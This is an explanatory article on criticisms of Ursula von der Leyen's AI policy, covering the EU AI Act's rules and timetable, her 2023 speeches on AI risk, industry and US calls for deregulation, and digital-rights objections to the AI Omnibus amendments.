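# Criticisms of Ursula von der Leyen's AI positions from safety, industry and rights groups

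## What did von der Leyen promise on AI in 2023, and what does the AI Act do?

Ursula von der Leyen, a German politician, has been President of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, since December 2019. In July 2024 the European Parliament elected her to a second term, which runs until November 2029. During her first term the EU passed the AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties according to how risky an AI system or model is. In 2023, while the law was still being negotiated, she gave two speeches on the dangers of AI that her critics still compare with her later record. Some of those critics think Europe regulates AI too heavily, while others think it protects people too little.

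### What a Commission President can do

Only the Commission can propose EU laws. To become law, a proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states. The Commission then helps to enforce the law. The President sets the Commission's policy direction and decides which Commissioner handles which subject, according to the EU's overview of the institution. But the 27 Commissioners, one from each country, usually act by consensus, and if they vote, hers counts the same as anyone else's. The President still has more power in practice than her single vote suggests, and a 2014 European Parliament research briefing already described an "increasingly presidential system" that was crowding out collective decisions.

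The AI Act took more than three years to become law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), and von der Leyen can fairly take credit or blame for that proposal. The Council of the EU settled its position in December 2022. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Parliament and the member states are therefore at least as responsible for the final wording as she is. However, a department of her own Commission enforces the rules for the most capable models.

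Much of the evidence about von der Leyen's personal views comes from speeches, especially the State of the Union address, the Commission President's yearly policy speech to the European Parliament. The EU treaties do not require the address, which dates from a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as a tool for holding the Commission to account. Announcements in the address commit her politically but do not change the law.

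### What the AI Act requires

The Act adds no duties for most AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The heavier rules, and nearly all the controversy, concern banned uses, high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The original Act banned eight practices:

- manipulating people in harmful ways
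- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- "social scoring" of citizens
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- reading emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinion or sexual orientation
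- live facial recognition by police in public places

The last ban has exceptions. A member state may pass a law that lets police use live recognition to pursue suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime, find missing people or victims of trafficking, or prevent a threat to life. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use, but in urgent cases they can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

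A high-risk system is one whose errors can seriously harm people. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, lists two ways a system can fall into this class. The first is to be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is to have an intended purpose that appears on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and migration.

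A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, must assess and reduce the software's risks before putting it on the market. It must also train the software on representative data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The company must then show in a formal assessment that the software meets these requirements, and enter it in a public EU database. An employer who buys the software must follow the instructions, put a named person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them. If the decision has legal effects, the applicant has a right to an explanation. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

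For general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and sit behind chatbots, the duties fall on the developer, whatever the eventual use. Every developer must document the model, pass technical information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. (Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation.)

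The part of the Act closest to safety advocates' concerns is its extra duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that come specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most capable models and that can spread widely, including to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As a cruder working test, the law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations). A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art evaluations, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The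 Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with biological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and models that "escape human control".

The Act exempts pre-release research and development, and systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must still tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building belongs to the most advanced class, so regulators can learn about the model before its release.

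The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities police most other systems. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the duties for general-purpose models are broad, the Act relies on a voluntary code of practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, with nearly 1,000 stakeholders taking part, and it covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission had expected it by April 2025 and published it that July. Companies that sign and follow the code can show more simply that they comply with the law. Those that decline have the same legal duties but must prove compliance by other means. Most developers of the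 most advanced models signed.

The law's original timetable spread these rules over three years:

| Date | What the original Act scheduled |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing; the AI Office's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
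| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products; deadline for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |

The AI Office got its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start then too, but the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

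### The September 2023 State of the Union address

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, generally known as the extinction statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously.

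Four months later, on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen read the whole sentence aloud to the European Parliament. According to the official text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she first said that AI would improve healthcare, raise productivity and help with climate change. She then told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" and introduced the sentence as something that hundreds of developers, academics and experts "warned us recently". She did not make the claim herself or say how likely she thought extinction was, but she went beyond neutral reporting by offering it as her one example of a real threat. Speaking for herself, she added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly.

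She proposed a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. For guardrails, she pointed to the AI Act, which she said was already "a blueprint for the whole world", and urged Parliament and the Council to adopt it as soon as possible.

On governance, von der Leyen proposed a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments the latest climate science. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would sit on the panel and assess AI's risks and benefits. She thought this would allow a fast, coordinated international response.

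To guide innovation, von der Leyen promised to open Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. She also promised to ask companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before the law took effect, much as seven large US companies had just accepted voluntary rules at home. She wanted all of this work to lead to minimum global standards for safe and ethical AI.

None of these measures was aimed specifically at extinction. The panel came closest, but it would have informed governments and had no power over developers. The speech did not promise emergency action. Earlier in the same address, von der Leyen had promised first proposals towards cutting companies' EU reporting obligations by 25%, and had announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on Europe's competitiveness. She had therefore made public her wish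 to reduce the burden on business before the AI Act passed.

### The Bletchley Park remarks

Seven weeks later the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where von der Leyen spoke on 2 November 2023. The published text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), is more specific about safety than the September address, though it does not mention extinction.

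She drew lessons for AI from other technologies. Quantum physics had led to both nuclear energy and the atomic bomb, and she concluded that society needs independent scientists with the means to evaluate risks and the freedom to call them out. Aviation became very safe because the industry investigates errors, publishes the results and acts on them. In cybersecurity, quickly shared alerts can stop the worst attacks from spreading. She said AI would need the same habits because "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested", so developers have to act fast when something goes wrong, before or after release.

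From these comparisons she drew four pillars for managing the risks of very complex AI systems:

- an independent scientific community, with public funding and access to supercomputers, that can evaluate AI systems
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing safety
- routine reporting and follow-up of every significant incident that errors or misuse cause
- an international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers"

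She said that the more capable and risky a model is, the more responsibility its developer should carry. But because public authorities answer for citizens' safety, she said, there also had to be binding rules and powers to intervene, "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". That phrase leaves companies plenty of room to govern themselves, with the state intervening if they fail. She called the binding rules guardrails and said they "are not barriers", because guardrails on a motorway keep traffic on the road so that it can proceed safely. She also backed the idea of a European AI Office, which negotiators were still discussing, to oversee the most advanced models and work with the new British and American AI safety institutes.

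The AI Act, which Parliament and the Council adopted the next year, has a European version of each pillar. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them and report serious incidents. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it alerts about dangerous models, as EUbusiness noted when the Act took effect. Enforcement began in August 2026, nearly three years after the speech. The 60-member panel had only recently met for the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). At Bletchley, von der Leyen had asked for standards and alerts that would work internationally, which no EU law can deliver by itself.

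Both speeches also presented regulation as good for the technology. In September she called the AI Act "the world's first comprehensive pro-innovation AI law". At Bletchley she listed its basic principles as supporting innovation, harvesting AI's benefits and regulating "only" the high risks. She kept to this line in January 2024, when she told the Davos meeting that "Europe must up its game" on AI and that its competitiveness depended on adopting AI responsibly, as the World Economic Forum's *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024) reported. Her critics tend to quote only one half of this message, although she had been saying both halves from the start. The extinction quotation alone makes her later enthusiasm for AI look like a reversal, and the talk of innovation alone makes her binding rules look like a broken promise.

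Technology companies and US officials say von der Leyen overregulates AI, while digital-rights groups say she is dismantling protections in the AI Act. Safety advocates say she warned of extinction in 2023 and then gave the matter low priority. That criticism became harder to make in September 2026, when she offered to help AI companies "pace the frontier", meaning slow the development of the most capable models.

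## Why did industry and US officials call her approach overregulation?

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known American attack on Europe's approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. European companies also complained that summer, but they asked for more specific changes, and many accepted the AI Act's principles.

### Vance and von der Leyen in Paris

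Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He attributed America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and predicted that over half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

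Vance named two EU laws. He treated the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police illegal and harmful content, as censorship. He said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left small firms with "endless legal compliance costs", so that some blocked European users. Joe Duball, in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that Vance did not mention the AI Act. Vance may well have had it in mind, given the subject of the conference, but the costs he described came from other laws. Von der Leyen's Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, but the GDPR took effect before she became President.

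The speech was mostly about investment. Rosie Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, observed that von der Leyen said the words "rules" and "regulations" only once, when defending the AI Act. In the official text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she described the Act's purpose as "one single set of safety rules" for 450 million people, in place of 27 different national ones. On this view, the Act saves companies paperwork, because without it a firm selling across Europe might have to follow a separate law in each country. She added that safety was in the interest of business, then conceded part of her critics' point by saying "we have to cut red tape. And we will."

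Her main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The day before, a group of more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, had announced €150 billion of that, which would come from international investors rather than public funds. She offered to "top up" the sum with €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes, according to *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025).

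Von der Leyen's promise to cut red tape was more likely part of a course she had already set than a reply to Vance, although she took the stage immediately after him, as AFP's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) reported. She did not address his attack in her speech, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. An investment plan of this size must also have been prepared before he spoke. In January the Commission had presented its "competitiveness compass", which the European Commission's *The Draghi report* (2025) calls a roadmap based on Mario Draghi's recommendations. Her promise of a 25% cut in reporting obligations dated from 2023, when Joe Biden was US President.

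American pressure may still have affected her tone. Trump had told the Davos meeting in January that EU fines on technology companies were "a form of taxation", according to Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025), so the Commission knew roughly what to expect in Paris. But European leaders wanted lighter rules for their own reasons. French President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, promised "We will simplify". According to Eunews, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, told the summit that EU rules overlapped too much and that the Commission would apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" way.

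### What companies and Draghi wanted changed

On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 large European companies and associations published an open letter to von der Leyen and three of her Commissioners. Until then large US technology companies had done most of the lobbying against the AI Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The signatories included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the Dutch chip-making machine manufacturer ASML, and Mistral, which had the most direct interest because it builds general-purpose models.

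The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due within a month. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reported their complaint about "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations". Overlap is a real problem for makers of medical devices containing AI, for example, because they must satisfy both product-safety law and the AI Act. The signatories accepted AI regulation in principle. They praised the EU's "careful balance between regulation and innovation" and said that AI must be subject to "simplified and practical regulation".

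Their strongest point was about timing. The Act sets out its high-risk requirements in broad terms, such as representative training data, and relies on technical standards to turn those terms into checks a company can carry out. The European standards bodies were running late, and a company that started work without the standards risked paying for a compliance system and then having to rebuild it. The Commission was also late with the code of practice for general-purpose models, which it had still not published when the companies wrote.

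The US Chamber of Commerce had made a broader version of the argument a month earlier. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, called the Act's language overly broad and its obligations unclear, and said that compliance demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses". The high-risk rules were still more than a year away, so any penalty from them came from preparing for the law.

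Cynthia Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the code of practice because it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. But the code exists to reduce uncertainty, and a developer that thinks it demands too much need not sign. Kaplan had also said in February, months before the final text existed, that Meta would not sign, and had called the code "unworkable and infeasible". OpenAI considered the code a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

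Draghi's criticism was harder for von der Leyen to dismiss because she had commissioned his report on competitiveness and welcomed its conclusions. At a Commission conference on 16 September 2025, a year after the report came out, he called for a pause to the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks" (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). He described the Act as a "source of uncertainty" and wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their actual capabilities and demonstrated risks.

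But Draghi criticized only part of the law. He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities", which is close to the opposite of Meta's view. Von der Leyen, speaking just before him, cited her record on AI and on cutting red tape and promised to "relentlessly stay the course", according to Columbia Gorge News.

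### The Commission's refusal and the later delay

The Commission answered the company heads the day after their letter. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he said the Commission had to enforce the deadlines because Parliament and the member states had written them into law.

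This was only a partial answer. The Commission cannot suspend a law on its own authority, but the companies had asked it to propose a change, which only the Commission can do. Some member states also wanted a pause. Poland planned to propose one formally at a ministers' meeting in June, according to Helzer and Torres.

Regnier mentioned a package of simplification measures due later that year and said the Commission was open to discussing when companies would have to start applying the code. When a journalist pointed out that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not expected until the following summer, he replied that they would be ready "when they will be ready". Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to seek a pause if the standards and guidelines were not ready.

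In November 2025, four months after the refusal, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the AI Omnibus. Parliament voted for the amended law on 16 June 2026, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs analysis *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*. The amendments delay the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12.

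The companies therefore got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, though less than the two years they had requested. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310073*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, still called for the pause to cover general-purpose models as well and for a legal requirement that the AI Office enforce the Act "in the spirit of innovation".

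The Commission's firm refusal in July to delay the rules is hard to reconcile with its November proposal to do so. The most charitable reading is that it was enforcing the law as it stood while waiting to see whether the standards would be ready on time. They were not, which was a practical reason for delay regardless of the merits of the rules. But companies had warned of this problem in July, and if the Commission was open to changing the dates, it could have said so then. By refusing, it signalled to businesses that they should prepare for August 2026, and those that did lost some of the benefit of preparing early.

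PISM argues that the EU adopted the Omnibus under pressure from the US government and American technology companies, and that the largest American providers gain most from it. It cites a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels had risen by more than 33% in two years, to €151 million a year. American pressure was certainly heavy, but PISM also lists Poland and Denmark among the governments that favoured deregulation, and Airbus, Siemens Energy and Mistral had their own reasons for wanting more time. These companies' support for a delay is also hard to reconcile with PISM's view that it harms European companies, although those that had already invested in compliance may well have lost out.

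### Did the AI Act hold back European AI?

Europe is well behind in building the largest models. Draghi said that in 2024 the United States produced 40 large foundation models (also called general-purpose models), China 15 and the EU three. These figures do not show that the AI Act caused the gap, because none of its duties applied before 2025. The high-risk rules, which drew most of the companies' complaints, do not yet apply.

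A law can have effects before it applies. Investors may avoid a start-up if they cannot tell what compliance will cost, and a company designing a medical product in 2024 had to plan for the rules of 2027. The Commission published its proposal in 2021, so these effects had years to build up. But the evidence for them is mostly statements from companies that would bear the costs, and the size of the effects is hard to estimate. Draghi cited research that the GDPR had raised data costs for EU firms by about 20% compared with their US peers, but he gave no such figure for the AI Act.

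His speech offered more concrete explanations for Europe's weakness:

- **Capital.** He called for stronger backing for early-stage companies and said that the EU's planned fund for growing start-ups would help only if it was large enough.
- **Energy.** Natural gas cost nearly four times as much in the EU as in the US, and industrial electricity more than twice as much on average. Power makes up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs.
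- **A fragmented market.** He wanted a single legal regime under which innovative companies could operate, trade and raise money in all 27 member states, as their competitors can in other large economies.

He also listed regulation, but he spent longer on the GDPR than on the AI Act. He blamed both the privacy law and the extra requirements member states had added to it. His second complaint somewhat weakens von der Leyen's claim that one EU law spares companies 27 national ones, because governments can still add to an EU law or enforce it differently. Her argument still has some force, since without the AI Act there might have been several national AI laws.

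The Act also covers American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU, so it does not simply put European companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals in their home market. It may still burden European companies more, because they tend to make more of their sales there and have smaller legal departments. In Paris, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not call for repeal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, he said Europeans could decide for themselves but "don't have to regulate more".

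*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, blames many layers of EU digital law for discouraging innovation and investment, and describes opportunities that Europe squandered over a quarter of a century. The claim that Europe's digital rules as a whole are costly has decent support, at least in the case of the GDPR. But the AI Act is too recent to explain more than a little of such a long decline, or to be the reason Europe has so few leading AI developers.

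### The American position by late 2026

The US government backed its criticism with trade threats. In the summer of 2025 the EU and the United States reached a trade deal that seemed to leave the EU's digital laws untouched. Within weeks Trump threatened extra tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate American technology companies. AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025) described the threat and urged her to stand firm. She therefore faced pressure from Washington, which called her rules an attack on its companies, and from European campaigners, who feared that she would trade those rules away.

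Trump restated his opposition to AI regulation on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust regulations". "Globalist" suggests that he was rejecting international control of AI, whereas "robust" would cover strict rules of any kind, including the EU's. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that China's President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety.

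In either wording, Trump's position is an obstacle to the slowdown that von der Leyen had offered to support two months earlier. Most of the leading developers are American, and the EU cannot set their pace unless Washington or the companies cooperate. The companies may be easier to persuade than the White House, since she took the phrase "pace the frontier" from people who work at them.

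## Why did digital-rights groups say she was weakening the AI Act?

Digital-rights groups had wanted a stricter AI Act than the one the EU passed, but in 2025 they defended it. They objected mainly to two decisions by von der Leyen's Commission. In February it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on compensation for people harmed by AI, and in November it proposed the AI Omnibus.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

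The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, during von der Leyen's first term. People who sue over harm from an AI system usually have to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when the evidence is inside the company's software. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its duties had caused the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. For example, a rejected job applicant who suspected a hiring tool of discrimination could have asked a court for records of how the tool worked.

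The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, dated 11 February, the day von der Leyen spoke in Paris. It gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement", although Parliament had not yet taken a position, and said it would consider whether to propose something else. Axel Voss, a German conservative from von der Leyen's party who was steering the directive through Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit large technology companies.

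The Commission had a reasonable argument that the directive mattered less than before. In 2024 the EU had updated its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. That law applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or a lost job. Digital-rights groups worry most about people with those complaints, who must still rely on existing national law.

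### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It contained the AI Omnibus and changes to EU privacy law. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, considered the privacy changes the most consequential part in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus* (2025). He objected in particular to new limits on people's right to see the data that companies hold about them. Parliament was still working on the privacy changes when it reached a deal with the Council on the AI Omnibus in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

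The AI part moved quickly because the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

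The delay to the high-risk rules received the most attention. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the start date would have depended on the Commission confirming that technical standards or other help, such as its own guidelines, were available. The rules would then have started six months later for uses such as hiring and 12 months later for AI inside regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes the confirmation step and keeps only those two dates. Companies can now plan for a fixed date, but the rules cannot start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

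Leufer regarded the delays as bad but less serious than other changes, because they postponed the Act's obligations without radically altering them. This is arguably too generous to the Commission. The original Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. Postponing the rules for 16 months therefore adds 16 months of new products to the exempt group. The Omnibus also makes clear that a company that has sold a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

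Since February 2025, the Act had required companies that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy training. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on companies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

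The Act also requires developers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market by then, the Commission proposed six extra months, but Parliament and the Council allowed four, until 2 December 2026.

The change on sensitive data is harder to judge from a rights perspective. A company cannot easily check whether its hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to one, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems (companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) use this data to detect and correct bias when "strictly necessary". The Commission proposed extending the permission to providers and users of any AI system or model, and lowering the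 test to "necessary". The final law keeps the wider group but restores the stricter test. Those newly covered may use the data only to address biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

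The AI Office, by contrast, gained power. The original Act already gave it a role in supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. The Commission proposed making the Office the only supervisor of these systems and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It wanted to define the Office's exact powers later, in secondary rules, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose fines. Parliament and the Council also left several areas to national authorities, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police or border authorities provide themselves.

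These powers will matter only if the Office has enough people to use them. The Commission estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the Office's new tasks, and that it could redeploy 15 of them from elsewhere. Under the final law, the Office is to have "adequate resources", but the EU's budget negotiations will determine the amount.

Parliament and the Council also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans also cover general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. On this point the amended Act protects people better than the original did.

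### A firm that exempts its own CV tool

Leufer's main objection concerned a less prominent change, which he said the Commission had not even mentioned in its press release. Suppose a firm sells software that sorts CVs and decides that the software is not high-risk. Hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but the Act lets a provider exempt its own system if the system does only one of the following:

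- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for a later assessment

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, can never qualify.

Whether the firm is right depends on what its software does with the CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would exempt a tool that organises CV information into a searchable database for recruiters. A tool that scores or ranks candidates would be high-risk, even if a recruiter can overrule it. Leufer called the four conditions "very broad", but the Commission wants regulators to interpret them narrowly. *Employment Spotlight*, an analysis by the Irish law firm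 McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the profiling rule alone disqualifies a substantial proportion of AI uses in HR from the exemption. The weakness is that the software firm applies these tests to its own product and saves money if it passes.

According to Leufer, von der Leyen's Commission originally proposed in 2021 to treat every system with a listed purpose as high-risk, and the exemption was added later, during negotiations. Access Now and other groups fought it, and Parliament's lawyers criticised it as too subjective. It survived because negotiators agreed that any firm using it would have to say so in a public database. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have kept the exemption but removed that requirement.

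The original list of what the firm had to enter, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, included a short summary of its reasons. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, does not. The public could therefore learn different things about the CV tool under each version:

| Information about the CV tool | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's name and contact details | Public | Not published | Public |
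| Tool's name and purpose | Public | Not published | Public |
| Which of the four conditions the firm relies on | Public | Not published | Public |
| Short summary of the firm's reasons | Public | Not published | Not published |
| EU countries where the tool is available | Public | Not published | Not published |
| Whether the tool is still on the market | Public | Not published | Public |
| Firm's full written assessment | Regulators, on request | Regulators, on request | Regulators, on request |

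With the original entry, a rejected applicant could have compared the firm's reasons with what the tool seemed to do. Under the proposal there would have been no entry, and the applicant might never have learned that the tool existed, because the Act makes employers tell applicants only about high-risk systems. Regulators could have requested the firm's assessment, but only if they knew which firm to ask. Leufer argued that the proposal would encourage unscrupulous firms to opt out and put honest ones at a disadvantage.

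The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning depends on the firm having classified its system correctly, which outsiders would want to check. The EU's data protection authorities largely sided with the campaigners. In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, they recommended keeping the registration duty because without it firms would have more incentive to claim the exemption wrongly.

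Parliament and the Council put the duty back in the May deal, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported. This was better than Leufer had predicted, as he had expected little help from Parliament. But the applicant will see only that the firm claims, for example, to perform a "preparatory task", not why ranking candidates should count as one. The exemption takes effect in December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules.

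The register was always going to give the public little information about policing and migration, where rights groups have some of their greatest concerns. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, entries for AI systems in these areas go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

### How the Commission prepared the proposal

Some objections were about procedure and would apply even if every amendment were sensible. The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing the options and estimating who gains and who loses. It published none for the AI Omnibus, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

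The negotiations showed that the Commission had other options. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead of a trigger, a shorter register entry instead of none, and a four-month grace period instead of six months. An impact assessment could have compared these options. The Commission published a staff paper on its reasoning and the expected savings, but this is a weaker check because it starts from the option the Commission had already chosen.

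In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several other urgent proposals, including an earlier omnibus on companies' environmental and human rights duties. The finding did not cover the AI Omnibus, which drew similar complaints about missing assessments and hurried consultation.

The Commission consulted more widely than some of the criticism suggests. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025 and 513 to a call for evidence that autumn. These totals do not show how many responses came from companies. The Commission also ran a panel for small and medium-sized businesses, which drew 106 responses, and held many private meetings. It lists no similar panel for people affected by AI decisions, such as job applicants or benefit claimants. It asked mostly about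 compliance costs and implementation problems, on which companies naturally had more to say.

Just before the launch, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions published an open letter calling on the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act and EU privacy law. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, helped organise it. The signatories argued that the Commission was dismantling protections and presenting this as technical streamlining. Leufer said Access Now did not oppose simplification as such and had long wanted simpler procedures for people trying to enforce their rights.

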